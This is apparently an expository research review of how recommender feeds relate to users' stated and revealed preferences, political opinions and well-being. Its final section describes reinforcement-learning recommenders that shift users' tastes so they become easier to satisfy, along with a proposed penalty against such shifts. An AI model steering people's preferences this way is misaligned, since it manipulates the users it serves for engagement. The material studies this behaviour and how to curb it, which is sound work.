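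The table shows the difference between the engagement-based and chronological feeds in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers vary.

| Outcome | Engagement-based feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| User wants posts like this, all posts | +0.06 |
| User wants posts like this, political posts only | −0.18 |
| Anger the author expresses | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
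| Reader's happiness after the post | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after the post | −0.17 |

The first two differences are small. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random post from the algorithm would be rated higher than a random chronological one about 52 times in 100, or about 45 times in 100 if both were political. Twitter's tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. So for political posts, the feed that kept people on the platform longer gave them less of what they said they wanted. A defender of revealed preference can point to the first row, where the algorithm scored slightly higher.

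Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each participant from the ten posts, out of about twenty, that the person had most wanted. It was less angry and hostile than the algorithm's feed, mostly because it contained fewer posts from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. A Democrat, for example, would have seen fewer posts from Republicans and fewer insults to Democrats, but about as many insults to Republicans. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without such hostility, hostility fell sharply and users did not see more posts from their own side.

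A real ranking by stated preference would draw on far more than twenty posts, and might include civil posts from political opponents that users would welcome. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated posts one by one rather than scrolling through a feed.

X has since rebuilt the system, so the audit's figures may not hold for today's feed. Twitter's ranking predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, while X's current formula includes fifteen actions.

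### What people want and what they wish they wanted

A person who says she wants to read something may mean that it tempts her or that she thinks she ought to read it. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They first had 898 people rate news articles on how much they actually wanted to read each one and how much they ideally would want to. They then trained one model on each set of ratings.

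In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 articles and then received a recommendation for one of ten other articles. The recommendation came from the actual-preference model, the ideal-preference model or a random draw. The ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual-preference model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. The figures are averages on a seven-point scale, except those in the first row.

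| | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Everyone read the recommended article, including those who had chosen a random one instead, so the ratings do not come only from people who chose the recommendation.

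A system trained to get clicks would recommend the scandal, and so would one trained to maximise enjoyment. Someone who thinks people read the news partly for fun could reasonably prefer that recommendation. The higher ratings for the finance tips may also reflect how people like to see themselves. Participants said they would pay 19% more for the ideal-preference service, but nobody had to pay, and one article is too little to show whether they would have used the service again.

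### Quick choices and slow ones

The evidence Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite for trusting deliberate actions over automatic ones comes from *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 981 people to pick four films from a list of 42. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose name was chosen at random to suggest a race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds, while others had fifteen minutes and a less stressful clock.

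Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the person recommending it seemed to belong to their own group. When participants weren't rushed, the difference was 1.4 points. The researchers then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the slower ones. The first ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the others, compared with about one place for the second.

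A second experiment, with 753 white men, did not reproduce the effect on choices. The own-group advantage was 0.5 points under time pressure and 0.8 without it, neither distinguishable from zero. The recommenders trained on these choices still favoured the men's own group, by 3.3 places when trained on rushed choices and 1.9 when trained on unrushed ones. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, which removes noise and lets a faint pattern affect the ranking. That could explain why the recommenders were biased at all, but not why the one trained on rushed choices was more biased, since the rushed choices themselves were no more biased than the others.

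Their audit of Facebook is more persuasive. They had 662 American users rate the posts from people among the first 60 items in their feeds. Among posts that users wanted equally, those from friends of their own race appeared 1.19 places higher on average. With 200 users in India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the difference was 1.11 places. For some of the Americans, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts they had reacted to or commented on:

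- Of the ten posts users most wanted to see, 44.7% came from their own racial group.
- Of the first ten posts Facebook showed them, 50.5% did.
- Of the ten posts they had most recently engaged with, 59.9% did.

Facebook's ranking therefore fell between what users said they wanted and what they did, as one would expect of a system that learns partly from behaviour. Facebook's friend suggestions showed no such bias, but this comparison is weaker evidence because the two systems differ in more than how carefully people use them. In addition, for friend suggestions the researchers asked users how familiar a person was rather than how much they wanted to see that person.

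On race, users' stated preferences were more open to other groups than their behaviour was. On politics, the Twitter audit found nearly the opposite, since ranking by stated preference removed opponents' posts. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their political side deliberately, not just by reflex. Asking people to slow down will not necessarily make a feed fairer to their opponents, and a designer who wants that has to justify it by its effects on other people.

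### What platforms learn from surveys

Platforms' own evidence shows that survey answers and behaviour often agree about single items. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* describes a short-video service that asks viewers, inside the player, how satisfied they are with the current video. The answers correlated strongly with what viewers did afterwards. The paper presents this as evidence that the questionnaire works, but it is equally evidence that behaviour is a fair guide to satisfaction with one video, at least among the very few viewers who answer. Meta's survey about Facebook Reels also supports this, because the model trained on it raised both ratings and engagement.

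But a viewer can be satisfied with each of forty videos and still regret spending the evening watching them. The questionnaire is designed to measure the immediate experience, so it can't detect this regret. Users' answers about a post's wider effects can also conflict with engagement, as Facebook found with its "bad for the world" model.

Engagement does not bring more informative videos either. *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation* (2026) scores videos on a seven-level scale of how deeply they present information. Lists from 13 recommenders scored about the same as random selections, and recommenders that achieved more engagement did not offer more depth. However, the researchers devised the scale themselves, and a viewer who wants to laugh has no reason to accept it as a measure of what she values.

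Surveys can't simply replace behaviour as evidence of what users value. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) notes that people often can't explain their own preferences. For example, they can know which nachos they like better without knowing how they decided. The paper therefore recommends combining self-reports with clicks and other signals.

### Paying for a limit on oneself

A time limit on an app only takes options away, so someone who expects to use the app tomorrow only as much as she now thinks is right would not pay for one. Someone who does pay must expect to be tempted to use the app more than that. Economists call this a self-control problem, and willingness to pay for limits is evidence of it that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how people should spend their time.

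For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in 2020. A randomly chosen group could set daily limits on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Changes to these limits took effect the next day, and users usually could not immediately override a limit once they reached it.

Of the participants given an optional feature for limiting their app use, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them into the final weeks. Over twelve weeks, participants with the feature used the six apps for 22 minutes a day less than those without it, a 16% reduction. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

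The researchers also paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It stayed lower after the payments stopped, by 19 minutes a day in the first three weeks and 12 in the next three, because using the apps less had weakened the habit. Allcott and colleagues put both results into a model and estimated that self-control problems, which habit makes worse over time, account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. By that estimate, participants used the apps about 45% more than they would have chosen to in advance.

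A defender of revealed preference can't easily dismiss this as mere talk, because setting a limit is also a choice. People set their limits in advance, kept to them for weeks and were willing to give up money for them. Their usage and their limits therefore reveal conflicting preferences, and the preference for the limit is more deliberate.

The problem looks much smaller in dollars. *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief by the same three economists, estimates that self-control problems cost each user about $4.62 over three weeks. That is about 28 cents per hour of excess use, at 48 minutes a day. The figure is low because people were nearly content to spend many of those minutes. The total loss for American users is about $20 billion a year, while the brief cites estimates that single platforms provide between $50 billion and more than $300 billion in annual consumer surplus.

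Participants differed widely. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones.

The experiment took place early in the pandemic and before short videos had spread across most platforms, so it may understate the problem today. Adjusting the sample to resemble American adults also raises the estimate. But the surveys guided participants through setting limits to match their ideal use, and a limit that users had to find in a settings menu would probably have less effect.

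### How people feel after leaving

If people use social media more than they want to, they might feel better without it. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) tested this before the 2020 American election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered $150 to a random 27% of users to stay off the platform for six weeks, and $25 to the rest to stay off for only the first week.

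The group that left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, and the group that left Instagram scored 0.041 better. The Instagram result was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. For comparison, psychological treatments improve emotional state by about 0.27 standard deviations on average. An earlier experiment, in which people left Facebook for four weeks, found an improvement of 0.09 standard deviations on a broader index of well-being.

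These gains are small, partly because people moved most of the time they had spent on Facebook, and all the time they had spent on Instagram, to other apps. The experiment therefore compares Facebook with other apps more than with time offline. It also included only people willing to leave the platforms for $25 a week, who may have valued them less than others did. Mood is only part of what people value, since someone may feel calmer without Facebook and still miss a cousin's photographs.

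### Using an app one wishes did not exist

In the deactivation experiments, participants left while most of their friends stayed, so they could miss conversations and invitations that continued without them. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students that compared leaving alone with everyone leaving together. The students had a financial reason to answer honestly because their answers determined whether they would receive a real offer to deactivate their accounts.

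| Average user's valuation, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment she would need to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment she would need if the researchers also asked other participants to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount she would pay for all participants at her university to leave, including herself | $24 | $6 |

Students who did not use the apps were on average willing to pay even more for everyone to leave. Among users who would prefer a world without the apps, the most common main reason for staying was fear of missing out, given by 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok. Only 5% of respondents would prefer a world without Maps, the non-social app used for comparison.

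A student's choice to use TikTok can therefore be sincere and still be a misleading measure of her welfare. For the average user, we can set the value of a campus without TikTok at zero.

| Situation | Value to her over four weeks |
|---|---|
| Nobody on campus uses TikTok | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including her | −$24 |
| Everyone uses it except her | −$79 |

Compared with a campus without TikTok, using it leaves her $24 worse off, but quitting alone would leave her $79 worse off. She isn't confused or weak-willed to keep using it. A standard measure of consumer surplus takes other people's use as given, so it counts the $55 difference as her gain from TikTok, even though TikTok has made her worse off overall. Bursztyn and colleagues argued in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025) that such measures fail whenever a product also harms people who don't use it.

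The same arithmetic shows how a ranking could make matters worse while looking successful. Suppose TikTok began to favour clips that make sense only to people who watched yesterday's. Being the only student without the app might then cost her $89 instead of $79, so she would need $65 to leave. Retention would improve even if the clips were no better and her position remained at −$24.

These figures come from students, and attitudes may differ among older adults and children. The share of users found to be in such a trap also depends on the question researchers ask. Judged by what they would pay, 60% of TikTok users would be better off if everyone left, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. For Instagram, the payment measure gave the lower figure, 46% compared with 57%. The payment question covered four weeks without TikTok on one campus rather than a world without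 it, which may explain some of the gap.

### When behaviour is a good guide

Behaviour is the most reliable evidence of what users value when a choice costs money, takes some thought and has a result the user can judge. Furniture purchases meet these conditions. Film choices are the next most reliable, although some of the extra viewing that Netflix gains from better recommendations may be worth little to the viewer. For most single posts and short videos, clicks and survey answers broadly agree.

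Behaviour is a poor guide to how much political anger people want to see, how long they want to scroll an endless feed, and whether they are glad a social network exists. It is a better guide for some users than for others. A platform that corrected everyone's feed for the average self-control problem would restrict many people who are content with their use and do too little for the 13% who lose more than 100 minutes a day. It could learn more about a person from whether she sets a limit and keeps it than from any average.

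Different disputes call for different measurements. If the question is whether someone watches on impulse, a platform can offer limits that take effect the next day and see whether she keeps them. If the question is whether she really prefers finance tips to scandals or only likes to think so, a better test than another survey would be to give her a feed ranked each way for a few months, then let her choose one at a small cost. Both sides should accept the result, because she would be making an actual choice, calmly and from experience. Schleef (2026) tried a short version of this test in the laboratory, recording people's preferences before they used any recommender. Participants chose better options with a recommender that served only their interests than with a biased one. They were also willing to pay for better recommendations, though the amounts varied widely.

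That test would not reveal a collective trap, because each student would still be choosing while everyone else stayed on the app. To find one, researchers have to compare how much people would need to be paid to leave on their own with how much they would pay for everyone to leave. They also have to ask people who don't use the app, whose losses never appear in its engagement data.

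## Do recommenders change what people choose and believe?

A recommender can influence a person in three ways. Suppose a music app puts a jazz album at the top of a listener's page. She may play it only because it came first, which is an effect on her choice. If the app also calls the album a "95% match", she may rate it more highly, which is an effect on her rating. Six months later, she may look for jazz in a record shop, where the app doesn't control what she sees. That would be a preference shift, a lasting change in her tastes or beliefs caused by what the system showed her.

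Each effect needs its own kind of evidence. To detect an effect on choices, researchers can randomly vary what a system shows and compare what people pick. For ratings, they have to vary the displayed rating while people watch or hear the same thing. For preference shifts, they need to randomly assign people to different feeds and later measure their tastes or beliefs outside the feed. If they looked only at what the listener played in the app, she might seem to have become a jazz lover because the app kept putting jazz first. The Chinese bedtime campaign raised the same problem. Late-night use was still higher eight weeks later, probably because the recommender had learned more about its users rather than because their tastes had changed.

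### What people pick

The best-established effect of recommenders is on what people choose. Research on both Netflix and MovieLens has found that people are more likely to watch a title if the site recommends it.

It is less clear whether recommenders narrow people's choices. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025) reports a large randomised experiment that compared posts picked by an algorithm with posts shared by other users. The algorithm showed people less novel content, meaning content that was varied and not redundant. But people were much more likely to engage with the novel content it did show, so what they engaged with was more novel overall. The experiment could therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether one measures what appears in the feed or what people engage with, and neither measure shows whether people's tastes changed.

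The order of items can also affect opinions. *Algorithmic Distortion of Informational Landscapes* (2019) describes a 2015 experiment by Epstein and Robertson, in which Americans read short biographies of the two main candidates in an Australian election and gave their first impressions. They then saw search results that the researchers had reordered. Participants paid most attention to the top links, and the order had a significant effect on their opinions. Most of them probably knew little about Australian politics, so the effect may be smaller on long-held views.

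### How a displayed rating changes people's own

The early evidence on ratings comes from the laboratory. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) reported three experiments in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences*. In two of them, people rated television programmes immediately after watching them. Their ratings moved towards the rating the system had displayed, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The effect was linear, so a displayed rating twice as far off moved viewers' ratings about twice as far. It also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, which suggests they were not just repeating the number they had seen.

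Jesse Bockstedt, one of the researchers, explains in Emory Business' *Online ratings systems shouldn’t just be a numbers game* (2020) that the effect persists even when the displayed ratings are random. It therefore can't be due only to good predictions matching the ratings viewers would have given anyway. In an experiment described by the University of Minnesota's Carlson School, each extra star beside a song also raised the amount participants were willing to pay for it by 10–15%.

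A viewer who saw a rating of four and a half stars may have enjoyed the programme more, or she may have enjoyed it no more than she otherwise would have and just given it a higher rating. The television experiments also can't show whether viewers would still have thought better of the programme a week later, because they answered straight after watching it.

Anchoring can make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a site shows a viewer a predicted rating of 4.5 stars for a film she would otherwise give 3, and her rating moves 30% of the way towards the prediction. She gives the film 3.45. The site's engineers record an error of 1.05 stars when the true error was 1.5, and they may train the next version on her inflated rating.

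Ratings are therefore a less independent check on clicks than they seem. A platform could get a better check by hiding its predictions from a random group of users and asking them what they thought of the items. The same team's *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019) found that graphical displays of predicted ratings reduced the bias more than numerical ones.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

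The most informative experiment on beliefs took place on X in the summer of 2023. Users could then choose between a chronological "Following" tab and a "For you" tab, where an algorithm reordered posts and added others from accounts the user didn't follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) used these tabs to run the experiment without the company's involvement.

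They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and asked them which feed they already used. About 76% used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and offered $2.50 to those who stayed on it and returned for a second survey. About seven weeks later, 4,965 people completed that survey.

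This let the researchers measure the effect of turning the algorithm on for the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and of turning it off for the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed.

Turning the algorithm on increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved an index of views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the 50th to about the 55th percentile. Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The table gives some of the answers behind the index and the share of participants who followed conservative accounts.

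| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of policy priorities that matched Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
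| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

In each row, the first two figures differ by more than chance would readily explain, while the last two are nearly the same. People in the second group had originally chosen the chronological feed, but after seven weeks their answers were close to those of people who had used the algorithm all along.

The difference between the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two effects were equal and opposite, turning it off would have moved the index by −0.12. The estimate was +0.02, and its reported P value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06, which excludes −0.12.

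Neither switch changed participants' well-being, party allegiance or affective polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these political loyalties are too rigid to change in a few weeks. The changes in opinion seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with hardly any among Democrats, but the sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

### Why the effect outlasted the algorithm

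A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed had, on average, nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts was only about one percentage point higher in the algorithmic feed. The algorithmic feed had a smaller share of posts from news organisations (11.3% versus 26.7%) and a larger share from political activists (27.3% versus 21.5%).

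Some users then followed the people they had discovered. Those who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists, but not liberal ones. This also changed their chronological feeds, where the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. There was no such difference before the experiment.

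Turning the algorithm off did not reverse this, because people kept following the same accounts. A user who has followed ten activists on the algorithm's suggestion will still see their posts in a chronological feed until she unfollows them, so her feed will differ from the one she would have had if she had never used the algorithm.

The new follows may not explain the whole difference between the two experiments. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated, used X more often and were more likely to use it for serious news. The difference remained when the researchers reweighted each group to resemble the other on such characteristics. But unmeasured differences, such as a stronger wish for control, might still have affected both which feed people chose and how they reacted to new content.

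Not all participants kept to their assigned feed, but 85% said they had done so always or most of the time. Among those who used the extension, the recorded rate was 89%. The main estimates compare all participants by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they kept to it, and estimates for those who complied were very similar.

The direction of the effect may be specific to X in 2023. X has since rebuilt its ranking system, and the experiment took place about a year before its owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump. However, an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Musk bought the company. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promotes whatever is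 engaging, which in this case happened to be conservative content. The same objective could favour the left in another country.

### The earlier result from Facebook and Instagram

Before the X experiment, the best evidence suggested that feed algorithms had little effect on political views. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 American election to move a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content, more content from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. But the researchers detected no change in their polarisation or political attitudes.

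The experiment tested only what happens when people who already use an algorithm stop using it, though many people took its result as evidence that algorithms don't shape opinions. Half of the X experiment tested the same change and also found no effect. Both results make sense if the algorithm influences people partly through the accounts it leads them to follow, because people still follow those accounts after the algorithm is turned off.

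Experiments in which people leave a platform provide some support for this explanation, because leaving cuts people off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. But people who leave also lose everything else on the platform, so this is weak evidence about the effect of followed accounts.

The explanation also remains untested on Meta's platforms, where the 2020 experiment had no group that turned the algorithm on. Facebook may simply influence opinions less than X does, because many of the accounts people see on Facebook belong to friends and relatives they would probably have connected with anyway.

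Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concluded that the Meta studies showed the limits of changing feeds to reduce polarisation. That conclusion is compatible with the X result, because an algorithm could have helped to form people's opinions even if removing it does little to change them back.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching a whole algorithm on or off changes many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only the position or number of certain political posts. They used a language model to score each political post on eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. They classed posts with at least four features as hostile.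 These posts made up about 11% of what participants saw before the researchers changed anything.

Two ten-day experiments on X during the 2024 election campaign involved 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in total. Participants saw their normal feeds for three days. A browser extension then began to alter the feeds of randomly chosen participants, while control groups kept their normal feeds. One experiment moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. The other added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

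| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after the experiment (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The changes in warmth are about as large as three years of the long-term American trend. Both are uncertain, with intervals from just above zero to about 4 or 5 points. But the two experiments moved people in opposite directions, as one would expect if the posts were the cause. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they are unlikely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

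This experiment is compatible with the finding that X's algorithm did not affect polarisation, because Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all of one kind of post, while X's own algorithm changed the overall mix of political content by a few percentage points. Their result shows that a ranking can change how people feel about their opponents, but not how much X's ranking was doing so. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge also reduced polarisation slightly by changing feeds over a longer period.

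The new rankings caused no statistically significant change in engagement, from which Piccardi and colleagues infer that any loss to a platform would be small. The experiment may have been too small to establish this. People who saw fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group, a difference that would be substantial if real but could be due to chance. The effects on anger and sadness no longer appeared in the survey after the experiment, and nobody tested whether the change in warmth lasted longer than a day.

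### Feeds that people like and learn less from

A change in belief can be an improvement if the new belief is closer to the truth. To test this, researchers need questions with checkable answers. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen included such questions in their online experiment, *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2024; final version 2026).

They first had about 500 Americans vote on 72 short posts covering six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The others were forecasts, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. A further 1,000 people then gave their beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100, read three posts on each topic and gave their beliefs again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five ways of choosing the posts:

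- at random
- by total votes, whether up or down
- by upvotes from the reader's own political side, to imitate a personalised engagement ranking
- by how evenly liberals and conservatives had upvoted them, a form of bridging
- by upvotes from the other side and indifference from the reader's own, which the researchers call intelligence-based ranking.

The last method aims to show people good arguments that their own side has neglected. The researchers judged it by accuracy and judged bridging by consensus, because the two can come apart. Suppose two people put the chance of a record July at 40 and 80. It did turn out to be the hottest on record, so the correct answer was 100. If a feed brings both of them to 60, they agree completely, but their average is no closer to the truth than before. In general:

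average individual error = error of the group's average + variance of beliefs

Errors here are squared distances from the truth. In the example, the variance falls from 400 to 0, so the average individual error falls from 2,000 to 1,600, but the error of the group's average stays at 1,600. Greater agreement can therefore make individuals more accurate on average without making the group's average more accurate.

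The personalised engagement ranking left people with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other method. This may be because people in the first group upvoted 57% of posts that agreed with what they already believed and 24% of those that didn't, so a feed based on votes from a reader's own side contains mostly posts that reader agrees with. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) reports that readers often found highly engaging posts interesting and insightful. A platform that asked users whether posts were insightful could therefore reward a ranking that misled them.

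The alternatives had mixed results. Bridging increased consensus on some topics and intelligence-based ranking improved accuracy on some, but neither was best throughout.

The evidence on accuracy rests on only three forecasts and about 200 people per method. The researchers compared the methods by drawing 10,000 samples of 100 people from each group. These samples overlap heavily, so drawing many of them adds little certainty, and the researchers avoided standard significance tests for this reason. Participants also read only three posts per topic and answered immediately, whereas real users can look things up or hear a counterargument later.

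### Years of exposure

Seven weeks is short compared with the years many people have spent on social media, and over years small effects could add up, level off or fade. They may level off, since in the X data people who switched to the algorithm gave much the same answers after seven weeks as people who already used it. If the effect kept growing, the longer-term users would probably be further to the right. But the two groups differed in other ways from the start, so this comparison is weak evidence.

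The experiments also can't show what people would believe if an algorithm had never ranked their feeds. Researchers have no earlier opinions to compare for someone who has only used a ranked feed, and turning the algorithm off now won't recover those opinions. Even the X users who started the study on the chronological feed had to select it, so many had probably tried the default first. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that the X study's findings don't cover newcomers either. A platform could find out by randomly assigning new accounts to a ranked or chronological feed and following them for several years.

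Experiments can also underestimate the effect of a feed because people talk to each other. If someone changes her mind because of her feed and then persuades a friend in the control group, the difference between the groups shrinks.

There is even less evidence about lasting changes in taste than about lasting changes in political opinion. Netflix came close to testing for them in a five-week experiment that showed some users more films or unscripted shows. It would also have had to give every group the same unpersonalised selection afterwards and check whether the users who had been shown more films still chose more of them. The usual recommender would have learned from the five weeks of viewing, so it would have kept showing those users more films whether or not their tastes had changed.

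## If tastes can be changed, whose tastes set the standard?

Suppose a user values an essay at 6 and a short clip at 4. If a platform shows her essays, her tastes stay the same. If it shows her clips for a month, she comes to value an essay at 3 and a clip at 9.

| | Essay | Clip |
|---|---|---|
| Her tastes at the start, or after a month of essays | 6 | 4 |
| Her tastes after a month of clips | 3 | 9 |

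Essays are better for her than clips by her initial tastes, 6 to 4, but clips are better by the tastes she has after a month of watching them, 9 to 3. Whichever feed the platform picks will leave her with tastes that favour it. Asking her later whether she prefers what she gets would not settle which feed is better for her, because she would say yes either way.

### Why long-run training can favour a change in taste

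A recommender that looks only one month ahead would choose essays, since clips are worth only 4 to her in the first month. Over two months, essays are worth 12 and clips 13, because clips bring 4 in the first month and 9 in the second. Each further month adds 3 to the clips' lead.

A company that trains its recommender for long-run satisfaction can change its users' tastes without anyone intending it. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which software tries many ways of recommending and moves towards those that earn the most reward over time. If people who see clips early engage more later, training favours showing clips early, even if the software has no concept of taste.

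*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes an incentive for recommender systems to make users easier to satisfy. Some tastes are easier to satisfy because the platform has more content for them, or because people who love one kind of content engage more than people who mildly like several.

Training a recommender to plan less far ahead does not reliably prevent bad influence on users. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of clickbait, which earns a click now but makes the user trust later recommendations less. A system that plans one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. A longer horizon removes some bad influence but rewards other kinds of influence.

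Some companies already train recommender systems for long-term results. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) discusses work at Spotify on recommendations for listening that develops over months. The engineers assumed that recommendations satisfy people in the long term largely by helping them form habits with particular items, so they added a model that predicts how strong a habit will become. People can form a habit of playing one podcast without their tastes changing, but such an objective rewards the system for creating habits as well as for finding them.

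### Penalising departures from "safe shifts"

The 2022 paper proposes that engineers estimate changes in taste before they release a recommender:

1. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model infers the tastes that would best explain each user's next choice.
2. They run the new recommender on simulated users based on this model and track how the users' tastes change.
3. They compare those changes with "safe shifts", which are changes they have little reason to worry about.
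4. They retrain the recommender with a penalty for departing from the safe shifts.

One candidate for a safe shift is no change at all. But people's tastes change anyway, so Carroll and colleagues add a second candidate, the tastes a user would develop if she saw random items. They call this the natural shift and treat it as an approximation to having no recommender. The penalised system then maximises a sum:

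score = value of what the user picks by her current tastes + its value by her initial tastes + its value by the tastes a random feed would have given her

In the opening example, suppose a random feed would leave the user's tastes unchanged. After a month of clips, a clip scores 9 + 4 + 4 = 17. An essay shown to a user who has seen only essays scores 6 + 6 + 6 = 18, so the system chooses essays. But a random feed would contain many clips. If it left her valuing both at 5, the clip would score 18 and the essay 17. The system's choice can therefore depend on a guess about how a random feed would have changed her tastes.

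The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose tastes drifted towards those they expected the feed to satisfy. The simulation also made users with certain tastes more predictable, which created an incentive for a recommender to push users towards those tastes. Each figure below is an average total over a user's whole simulated history.

| Recommender | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By random-feed tastes | Total |
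|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-run recommender changed users' tastes and then satisfied the new ones, but the same users would have found its choices worthless before the change. Even the short-sighted system shifted tastes in the same direction, though less far. The penalty largely prevented these shifts, but it cut the long-run system's engagement by about 30%. The paper describes this loss as slight, but few companies would agree. The penalised systems' higher total is also less impressive than it looks, because they were trained to maximise it.

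The systems in the table learned directly from the simulated users, which a company could not safely do with real people. The penalised long-run system still reached 15.52 by the users' true tastes when it was trained on the learned model instead. But the learned model overestimated the score of the unpenalised system trained in the same way, putting it at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. The estimates still ranked the two systems correctly, but an engineer relying on them would have underestimated the harm.

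Nobody knows real people's true tastes, so such a model cannot be checked against them. The method also requires engineers to specify in advance how tastes lead to choices. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this problem to building a sonar without knowing the speed of sound.

### What a random feed did on a real platform

An experiment in India put the random baseline into practice. For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with a TikTok-like platform that showed random posts to about two million users from February to December 2023. She compared 63,041 active Hindi-language users in this group with 168,773 who kept the personalised feed, focusing on "toxic" posts, mainly abuse of India's Muslim minority.

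Over a month, users with random feeds spent 35% less time on the platform and saw 27% fewer toxic posts than users with personalised feeds. When they did see a toxic post, they were 18% more likely to share it. Those with the strongest interest in such posts sought them out or spent more time on other apps. In surveys, the two groups' political attitudes were indistinguishable, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a difference of five percentage points.

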